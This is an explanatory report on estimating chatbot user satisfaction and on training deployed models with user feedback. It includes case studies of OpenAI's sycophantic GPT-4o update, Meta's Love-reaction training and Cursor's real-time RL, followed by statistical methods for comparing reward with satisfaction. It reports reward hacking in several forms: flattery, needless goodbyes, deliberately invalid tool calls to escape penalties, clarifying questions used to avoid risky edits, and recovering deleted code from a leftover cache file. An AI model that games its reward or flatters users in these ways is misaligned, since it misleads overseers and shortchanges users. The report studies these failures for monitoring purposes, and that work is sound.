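Since so few users rate anything, companies use language models to read conversations and estimate how satisfied the users were. Microsoft's SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), which Lin and colleagues developed, works in three steps:

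1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users marked with a thumb and extracts up to three reasons for each user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. It condenses these reasons into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction, such as thanking the chatbot, and ten signs of dissatisfaction, such as correcting it.
3. For a new conversation, it decides which signs are present and gives each one a weight from 1 to 10. Absent signs get zero.

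The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction,

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{10} d_j$$

so it can range from −100 to 100. A developer can see which signs produced a low score, which a single number from a reward model doesn't offer.

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 Bing Copilot conversations, using about 400 of them to learn the rubric. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of the estimator's labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). SPUR scored 75.4%, GPT-4 without the rubric 68.3%, and an off-the-shelf reward model 52.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the reward model's low F1 to its training, which doesn't reflect the view of the person in the conversation. The rewards it assigns can therefore differ from user satisfaction before any over-optimisation.

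SPUR's results depend on the setting. A rubric learned from Bing Copilot did worse on three sets of task-oriented dialogues, such as restaurant bookings, than rubrics learned from those dialogues. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) later tested SPUR on the same three sets but added a neutral category, which SPUR wasn't designed to predict. On one set, precision, recall and F1 were all below 50%, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported all three above 72%.

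An estimator's measured accuracy also depends heavily on who supplies the correct answers. Estimators often agree well with outside observers. In *GAUGE*, two language-model judges correlated with the human panel at 0.85 and 0.83, about as highly as the panel members correlated with one another. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that manual review matched a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the judges agreed with human annotators in 76.3% of comparisons without ties, more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

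Automated judges agree much less with the users themselves. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 chatbot responses that 90 Chinese users had rated from 1 to 5 in their own conversations. General-purpose language-model judges correlated with these ratings at only 0.16 to 0.21, and a SPUR-style estimator at 0.13. Using the same user's past scores for similar turns gave 0.33. The best estimator, which summarised each user's past ratings and preferences, reached 0.36. Satisfaction evidently depends a good deal on the person, and an observer who sees one conversation can't know that this user wanted a shorter answer or rarely gives a 5.

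Satisfaction was also hard to judge from users' messages in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues had a model label the user's next message as showing a good interaction, a bad one or neither. They measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The classifier scored 0.14 against the human majority, and pairs of humans scored 0.20 with each other. The annotators saw the user's messages but not ChatGPT's answers, which made their job harder.

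Thumbs ratings provided a second test of the classifier. It chose "good" 9.5 times as often as "bad" after a thumbs-up, and chose the two about equally often after a thumbs-down. Thumbs-up are much more common, so if the classifier gave a verdict equally often in both groups, slightly more than half of the messages it labelled "bad" would have followed a thumbs-up.

### Missed dissatisfaction

Estimators are worst at finding unhappy users, which is mainly what a monitor is for. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 was right in 83.3% of the cases where it detected dissatisfaction, but it found only 48.4% of the cases that human annotators had marked. Liu and colleagues' detector, based on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, found 35.9% of all feedback when labeling whole conversations. It found 69.2% on an easier test, with short excerpts that always contained feedback, so a high score on an easy test may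 not hold for real logs. Many standard tests hide this weakness because most of their users are satisfied, as *CAUSE* points out for task-oriented dialogue.

A detector that misses half of all complaints can still track a trend if it always misses half. But a new model can change how people complain, and so change the share the detector misses. If the model's answers sound more authoritative, for example, users might question them more politely, and the detector would count fewer complaints even if the answers were no better.

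Asking a language model more specific questions can improve its estimate of user satisfaction. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) reports that when researchers asked a language model directly for a user's overall satisfaction, its answers were less accurate than guessing the average every time. Adjusting the answers to each human judge's scoring habits raised the correlation only to about 0.2. When the researchers instead asked about eight narrower qualities and trained a model to combine the answers, the error was about half that of guessing the average.

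Even an accurate estimate of satisfaction is still an automated reward metric, and it may share errors with the reward model it is meant to check, such as giving credit for a confident tone. It can also reproduce flaws in human ratings. The judges in *GAUGE* closely matched human satisfaction, including its failure to track success. A company that relies on estimates still needs to check them against some direct ratings from its own users, and it should not use the estimator in training.

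### When feedback becomes training data

That separation is hard to maintain, because developers may also want to train models on the feedback in conversation logs. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 examples and reports that training on them helped. Liu and colleagues got mixed results. They trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to favour the kinds of answers that users had praised and avoid the kinds they had complained about. With feedback from Chatbot Arena, the model's score stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

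Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote the criticised answers after seeing the user's complaint, and they trained Vicuna on the new versions. Vicuna scored 6.68 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.53 when the stronger model hadn't seen the complaints. On WildBench it scored lower, at 24.5 compared with 28.7. One explanation they offer is that learning to guess what users left unsaid makes a model worse at following detailed instructions.

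Some of the noise in user feedback favors compliance over refusal. On Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with harmful requests, to encourage them to continue. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on conversation logs, notes that users may respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, and it filters out such cases. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in Liu and colleagues' samples and were about equally common before praise, complaints and ordinary messages, so they probably have little effect on an overall average. They could matter a lot after an update that changes how often the model refuses.

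A bias against refusals in user feedback is worse for a monitor than random noise. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but this bias would make a safer model look worse however much data the company collected. A reward model trained on the same feedback would share the bias, so comparing its scores with that feedback couldn't reveal it.

The table compares the signals on these points. Its volumes come from the products described above and could be quite different elsewhere.

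| Signal | Volume | Delay | Coverage | Independence from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | About 0.1–0.6% of turns | Moments | A small minority, mostly pleased | Low where thumbs feed the reward, as at OpenAI |
| Emoji reactions | About 0.1% of messages for Meta's Love reaction | Moments | People who use reactions | Low if the company trains on them |
| Side-by-side choices | As many as the company requests, minus skips | Moments | People willing to compare two answers | Often low, since reward models learn from such choices |
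| Surveys | Low; 171 responses in the Copilot trial | Days to weeks | People who accept the invitation | Probably high, as answers are few and late |
| Complaints and rephrasings | From about 7% of turns to over half of later turns, depending on the definition | One message | People who continue the conversation | Low where developers extract them for training |
| Edits kept or undone | High; one record per suggestion | Seconds to days | Work done inside the tool | Low if kept edits earn reward |
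| Human escalation | Depends on the product's design | Usually the same conversation | Services with human agents, minus people who give up | High unless the company rewards the model for avoiding handovers |
| Return visits | One record per recognised user per period | Weeks | Nearly all recognised users | Fairly high, unless the company trains on predictions of them |
| Satisfaction estimated by a language model | As many conversations as the company pays to process | Minutes to hours | Best where users write follow-up messages | Low if it shares labels or blind spots with the reward model |

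## What happened when deployed models were trained on user signals?

OpenAI, Meta and the code-editor company Cursor have each published an account of training a deployed model on its users' reactions, and each account includes a failure. The only evidence for the Meta and Cursor cases is the companies' own accounts. Reporters have also interviewed OpenAI employees, and the resulting reports differ in places from the company's account.

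### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained on user choices long before the failed update. ChatGPT showed people two responses side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Low (2025) reposts in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors liked it far more than the company had expected. Engineers therefore kept using user signals in later updates, although some colleagues warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

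The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward for user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Two changes each add 20 percentage points to approval's share of the total weight, which starts at zero. With either change alone, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so testing them separately would show no problem. With both, approval has 40% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

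OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. OpenAI was also training on the ratings and side-by-side choices, so they were not an independent check.

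OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The two accounts differ on what the human testers noticed. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned more specifically that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before launch. In both accounts, the A/B results outweighed the testers' doubts.

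| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders receive emails from people who feel that ChatGPT understands them as nobody else has. OpenAI releases an update known internally as GG late in the month. |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out HH to all users over two days. |
| 25–27 April | Users complain about flattery. Staff monitor early usage and feedback, and by Sunday the 27th they conclude that the model is not behaving as intended. |
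| 27 April, late at night | OpenAI changes the system prompt as a stopgap. |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours. |
| 29 April | Altman announces that free users are back on the earlier version and that paid users should follow later that day. |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation. |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, so OpenAI could change it without retraining the model. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the wording from before and after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier prompt in his copy included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". That wording may have encouraged flattery, but OpenAI attributed the problem to training. It later noted that changing a system prompt has a more limited effect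 than changing the training.

The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The restored version, GG, had a milder form of the same fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

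### Why the A/B test missed it

User complaints exposed the problem after launch. OpenAI's account gives no figures for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or return visits then, so it isn't clear whether average satisfaction fell or a vocal minority objected while most users stayed happy.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who likes one compliment may tire of repeated ones, or may start to believe them. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records a reaction to a single response, and a short A/B test measures only the beginning of a longer period of use.

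Return visits cover a longer period, but treating them as a sign of success can reward harmful use. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month and also analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a rise in daily use isn't good evidence that a chatbot is serving people well.

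Serious harm can also be too rare to noticeably affect an average. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Even if all of them had been dissatisfied, the overall satisfaction rate would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points. At the time of the April update, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so a distressed user who talked to the chatbot for hours every day would have looked like a loyal one.

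### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- run an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches
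- improve its offline and A/B tests
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

None of these commitments specified a number at which OpenAI would stop a launch or roll back a model.

OpenAI had also said that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The post didn't define the new measures, and OpenAI continued to track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

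OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first figures on sycophancy. Using conversations representative of real traffic, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In real responses sampled from early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paid users.

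The drop on the test messages was 64%, so the offline and online results agree fairly well. The online figures are more valuable because they come from real conversations, although OpenAI called them preliminary. But training also rewarded a low sycophancy score, so if OpenAI used the same scorer for its measurements, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects.

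The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But many users disliked GPT-5 and complained about its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

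Comparing the sycophancy score with user satisfaction could have raised a warning here, because the score improved while many users complained. But returning everyone to the old model would have brought the flattery back. Some drop in satisfaction is likely when a company corrects a fault that users enjoyed, and distinguishing that drop from a real failure requires other evidence.

User feedback regained influence in December 2025, when Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and cited a top position on LM Arena as an example of the goal. According to Low's repost, OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

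### A second stray reward at OpenAI

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes another unintended effect of a reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to check for them too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

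A later investigation traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward used to make the model sound nerdy tended to be higher for answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced it, because some of the model's own answers that mentioned goblins had entered its training data.

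This reward encouraged a chosen style and didn't come from user feedback, but the case is relevant here because user complaints and employees' observations led OpenAI to investigate. No test score had collapsed, and one goblin in an answer could be charming. OpenAI then measured the trend with a word count. Removing the reward didn't immediately solve the problem, because GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

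OpenAI now also tests new models on recent traffic before launch. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations between users and GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final response for each. An automated system then labelled the new responses for disallowed content and deception. This can reveal a change in behaviour before anyone uses the new model. OpenAI calls the method experimental because, when it regenerated responses with GPT-5.4, the estimated rates of these problems differed from those in the original conversations. Since nobody replies to the new responses, the method can't measure how satisfied users would be.

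### Meta's training on Love reactions

Meta's experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), shows cause and effect more clearly because it compared models that differed only in how strongly training rewarded user approval. The experiment used Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Its users can hold down on a response and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction.

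To choose a signal, Han and colleagues checked which first-day reactions correlated with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after starting. They controlled for some other differences, such as how many prompts the person sent on the first day. For each additional 10 percentage points of responses with a given reaction, the odds of retention were 8% higher for Love, 5% higher for thumbs-up, and 7% lower for thumbs-down. They chose Love reactions partly because of this result.

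That is weak evidence for training on Love reactions. People who already like a product are more likely both to give Love reactions and to return, so more Love reactions need not cause more returns. The strongest training in this study raised the Love rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of responses. Even if Love reactions did cause people to return, the 8% figure implies that this increase would improve the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

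Han and colleagues then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a response would get a Love reaction. They used a million examples, chosen so that 10% had received one. In pairs where only one response had a Love reaction, P[Love] scored that response higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data hardly reduced this bias against refusals, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counter it.

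To test P[Love] against real behaviour, Han and colleagues averaged the P[Love] scores of ten earlier candidate models over the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each model's average with the change in Love reactions in its live A/B test, and found a correlation of 0.95. They concluded that Meta could use P[Love] to block releases that would reduce Love reactions, as long as it also checked helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

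None of those ten models had been trained directly on Love reactions, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen once P[Love] became a training target. To test this, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for P[Love]. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

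| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live Love reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

When P[Love] was used as a training target, its average rose by 18% and 33%, and live Love reactions also rose, by somewhat less. The reward model therefore still predicted the direction of the user signal, but Love reactions were a weak indicator of good answers.

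The live gains are less precise than they look. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, compared with about 1,097 for the moderate version. Han and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7% for that increase. They treat every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger and the moderate gain might be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the aggressive version's gain.

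Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the moderate version's gap of 0.07 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 52% that people prefer the baseline's answer, which is a slight loss. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 raises that probability to about 56%, a noticeable loss.

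The helpfulness score is a proxy based on the preferences of Meta's annotators, and the live test didn't measure helpfulness directly. Part of the drop may also have happened because the other two goals had a smaller share of the total weight, rather than because Love reactions reward unhelpful answers. Still, training rewarded the helpfulness score in all three versions, so a fall in it is more convincing than a rise would have been.

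### Why the model said goodbye

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Response length barely changed, so monitoring for longer answers would not have detected the shift.

The trained models also began ending conversations, because training rewarded responses likely to receive a heart and users often give one as a closing gesture. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One response with a high P[Love] score answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. When someone typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

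Han and colleagues found the problem through the helpfulness score and by reading responses. They report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate version didn't repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version already showed more than half of the increase in "bye", along with the drop in follow-up questions. Counting these features revealed the drift at a lower level of optimisation than looking for absurd conversations did.

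Meta's chatbot ended conversations too early, while OpenAI's HH was too prone to prolonging them. Training on user approval can therefore push a model in opposite directions, depending on when people tend to express approval. A detector designed to catch needlessly prolonged conversations could have missed the problem with Meta's chatbot.

Han and colleagues suspect that such behaviour gains reactions but reduces long-term engagement. To limit it, they tried several weights and chose a moderate one. For future work, they suggest rewarding P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is also high. This could still reward a friendly farewell at the natural end of a conversation, but not a needless one in the middle.

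### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor uses a much faster cycle to train Composer, the model that writes and edits code in its editor. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described each round of this training:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions between users and the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights.
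3. It runs the new version on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. It works this quickly so that each version is trained on data that it, or a very similar version, produced. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

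Jackson and colleagues used the method on Composer 1.5 and measured the results in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These results from real work are encouraging, but the researchers give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also aren't independent of the training, since they resemble the user responses that supply the reward.

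The process allows an update every five hours, but Cursor has not updated every model since at that rate. In late April 2026, a support reply in the Cursor forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026) explained that Composer 2 was a fixed version that Cursor did not retrain every five hours.

The training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by deliberately sending an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

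Suppose, for example, that Composer attempts 100 tasks and solves 60, earning a reward of 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Its average reward is 0.20. If it sends broken calls on 30 of the tasks it would have failed, those examples are dropped from the data, leaving 60 successes and 10 failures. The average rises to 0.71, even though users still get only 60 solved tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and giving them negative rewards, but Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

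In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage. Editing rates would have dropped steeply if Cursor had left the reward alone. Its staff caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

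The user signals might have made this failure look like progress. If Composer attempts only easy edits, a larger share of them will probably survive in the code. A developer who gets a polite question is also more likely to answer it than to complain. The problem was visible in the volume of edits because that measured how much work Composer was attempting, whereas a survival rate covers only the edits it made.

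Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, since real users want to get their work done and will react to a model that cheats. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. In both of their examples, the reward did not capture what users wanted because of flaws in how Cursor converted behaviour into rewards. Cursor's staff discovered the second flaw through monitoring.

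Cursor has since reported reward hacking that users could not have caught, because it happened in training tasks that involved no users and produced no satisfaction data. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code's definition from it. Cursor discovered this with automated monitoring tools.

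### What raised the alarm

| Case | Automated metric | User signal | Failure | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Offline tests, which looked good | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and daily return, which also looked good | Flattery and validation of users' doubts or anger | Testers' unease before launch, which OpenAI overruled; users' complaints afterwards |
| Meta, Love reactions | P[Love] rose; the helpfulness score fell | Love reactions rose | Needless goodbyes and less helpful answers | The helpfulness score and people reading responses |
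| Cursor, broken tool calls | A reward that left out invalid calls | User responses, which supplied the reward | Deliberate errors on hard tasks | Not reported |
| Cursor, clarifying questions | A reward with no penalty for unwritten code | User responses, which supplied the reward | Questions in place of risky edits | Monitoring of how often Composer edited code |

None of these is a documented case of a company recognizing a problem because its reward rose while user satisfaction fell. At OpenAI, both measures looked good before launch. At Meta, the user signal rose while the helpfulness score fell, which is the reverse of the pattern the paired check is meant to catch. At Cursor, the reward came from users' responses, so reward and satisfaction were never measured separately.

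At Meta, the result of a paired check would have depended on the automated metric used. A team that compared Love reactions with P[Love] would have seen both improve and approved the aggressive version as the best of the three. If the team had used the helpfulness score instead of P[Love], it would have seen a disagreement and had a reason to read the conversations.

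## How can the gap between reward and satisfaction be measured?

A chatbot's reward and its users' satisfaction are measured in different units. If the reward rises by 0.3 points while the share of thumbs-up ratings falls by 0.4 percentage points, the figures alone don't show which change is larger or whether either is unusual. To compare them, a team has to measure both changes against the same older model and convert them to a common scale.

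### Calculating a gap

No standard formula for this comparison seems to exist, but a simple one takes four steps:

1. Give the new model and its predecessor the same fixed set of prompts, and score the responses with a reward model whose weights never change. Also score a random sample of live conversations from each model.
2. Over the same days, measure the user signal among people on the new model and in the holdback group, which stays on the old one.
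3. Divide each change by its normal variation, which is the standard deviation of that change across past releases that caused no trouble.
4. Subtract the satisfaction result from the reward result.

In symbols, with $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_U$ for the changes in the reward and the user signal, and $s_R$ and $s_U$ for their normal variations,

$$G = \frac{\Delta_R}{s_R} - \frac{\Delta_U}{s_U}$$

In an invented example, a company's reward normally varies by 0.1 points between releases, and its share of thumbs-up by 0.2 percentage points. A new model raises the reward by 0.3 points and lowers the thumbs-up share by 0.4 percentage points. Relative to normal variation, the reward has risen by 3 units and satisfaction has fallen by 2, so the gap is 5.

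To judge whether 5 is large, the team needs to know how much the gap normally varies. Each term has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary releases. If the two vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a gap of 5 is about three and a half standard deviations. If they have a correlation of $\rho$, the gap's standard deviation is $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 1, so the same gap is five standard deviations. A gap of a given size is therefore stronger evidence when the two measures have usually moved together.

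These figures are rough, because few companies have a long record of comparable releases. A standard deviation calculated from ten releases can easily be wrong by a quarter. Companies also tend to release models whose reward went up, so the usual change in reward may be well above zero. The team should subtract it before dividing.

The gap also leaves out something important, as more invented results show.

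| Reward | Satisfaction | Gap | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | 5 | The reward may have stopped tracking quality |
| +3 | +3 | 0 | The model improved, or both measures favour the same fault |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | The model or the service got worse |
| 0 | −3 | 3 | Users are less satisfied and the reward missed it |
| +6 | +3 | 3 | Both improved, the reward more than satisfaction |

The gap between reward and satisfaction can be zero for a good release, where both are high, or for a bad one, where both are low. It would also be zero in a case like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, where the offline tests and user signals both looked good. A team that tracks only the gap would miss these cases, so it also has to track the levels of reward and satisfaction.

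### Keeping the comparison fair

With fixed prompts, a change in what people ask can't affect the result. But the fixed set goes out of date, while the live sample includes new kinds of requests that nobody anticipated.

The holdback group matters because things other than the model can change after launch. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts, user populations, retrieved documents, tools and refusal policy. Most of these changes affect the holdback group too, so they largely cancel out in the comparison.

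If a language-model judge supplies the automated score, the team must freeze its prompt too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment with a judge that accepted or rejected answers after seeing a few labelled examples. The researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples. Examples that leaned towards "yes" raised the judge's acceptance rate to as much as 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus, while examples that leaned towards "no" had no comparable effect. The experiment covered one judge and one answering model, but it shows how a seemingly harmless edit to a judge's prompt could look like a large improvement in the product.

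### How many messages a comparison needs

A company can score as many responses as it can pay for, so the precision of the gap depends mostly on the user signal. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

$$n = \frac{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations in each group, $\bar p$ is the average of the two proportions and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The $z$ values depend on the error rates the team will accept. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

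Suppose that users react to 0.1% of messages, the rate for Love reactions at Meta, and the team wants to detect a relative fall of 10%, to 0.09%. Then $\bar p$ is 0.00095 and $\delta$ is 0.0001, so

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.00095 \times 0.99905 \times 7.85}{0.0001^2} \approx 1{,}490{,}000$$

The team needs about 1.5 million messages in each group. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many.

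A holdback group is usually much smaller than the group on the new model. Even with unlimited data on the new model, the comparison would need about 750,000 messages from the holdback group, which would take at least a week to collect at 100,000 messages a day.

More frequent signals require much less data to monitor. Negative sentiment appeared in about 7% of turns in the logs of Google's coding assistant. Detecting a 10% relative rise from that level takes about 22,000 turns per group, roughly one-seventieth as many. This assumes that the sentiment detector works equally well on both models.

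### Why one user's messages count for less

The calculation above treats every message as independent evidence. But the company randomly assigns users, not messages, to models, and a person who likes giving hearts may give many. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) calls the user the randomisation unit and the message the analysis unit. When these units differ, ordinary confidence intervals are usually too narrow.

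If every user sends $m$ messages, and reactions to two messages from the same user have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than the naive formula gives by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten messages per user and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.18. At that factor, the 9.7% rise in hearts that Han and colleagues reported for their moderate model would barely lose statistical significance. The 28% rise for their aggressive model would remain significant up to a factor of almost nine.

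Real users send different numbers of messages, so the reaction rate is a ratio of two quantities that both vary. The delta method, a standard approximation for the variance of such ratios, starts from two totals for each user: $S_i$, the number of reactions, and $N_i$, the number of messages. With $k$ users,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{reaction rate}) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S_i - r\,N_i)}{k\,\bar N^{2}}$$

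where $r$ is the reaction rate across all messages and $\bar N$ is the average number of messages per user. The difference $S_i - r\,N_i$ is how many more reactions a user gave than the overall rate would predict from that user's number of messages. The number of users is what matters here, so a thousand messages from one enthusiast add very little. Economists usually handle the same problem with cluster-robust standard errors, and Deng, Lu and Qin (2021), in *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator*, argue that the two methods are equivalent. A team can use whichever its software offers.

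Correlation affects planning as well as analysis. In a worked example by Zhou and colleagues, the standard formula gives 1,440 sessions per group, while the corrected one gives about 3,990. When they applied their method to real traffic, one test needed four weeks instead of the one week given by the standard formula. The 1.5 million messages above are therefore a minimum. A longer test also collects more messages from the same people, so the team has to estimate the variance from past data that cover an equally long period.

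### Checking the results every day

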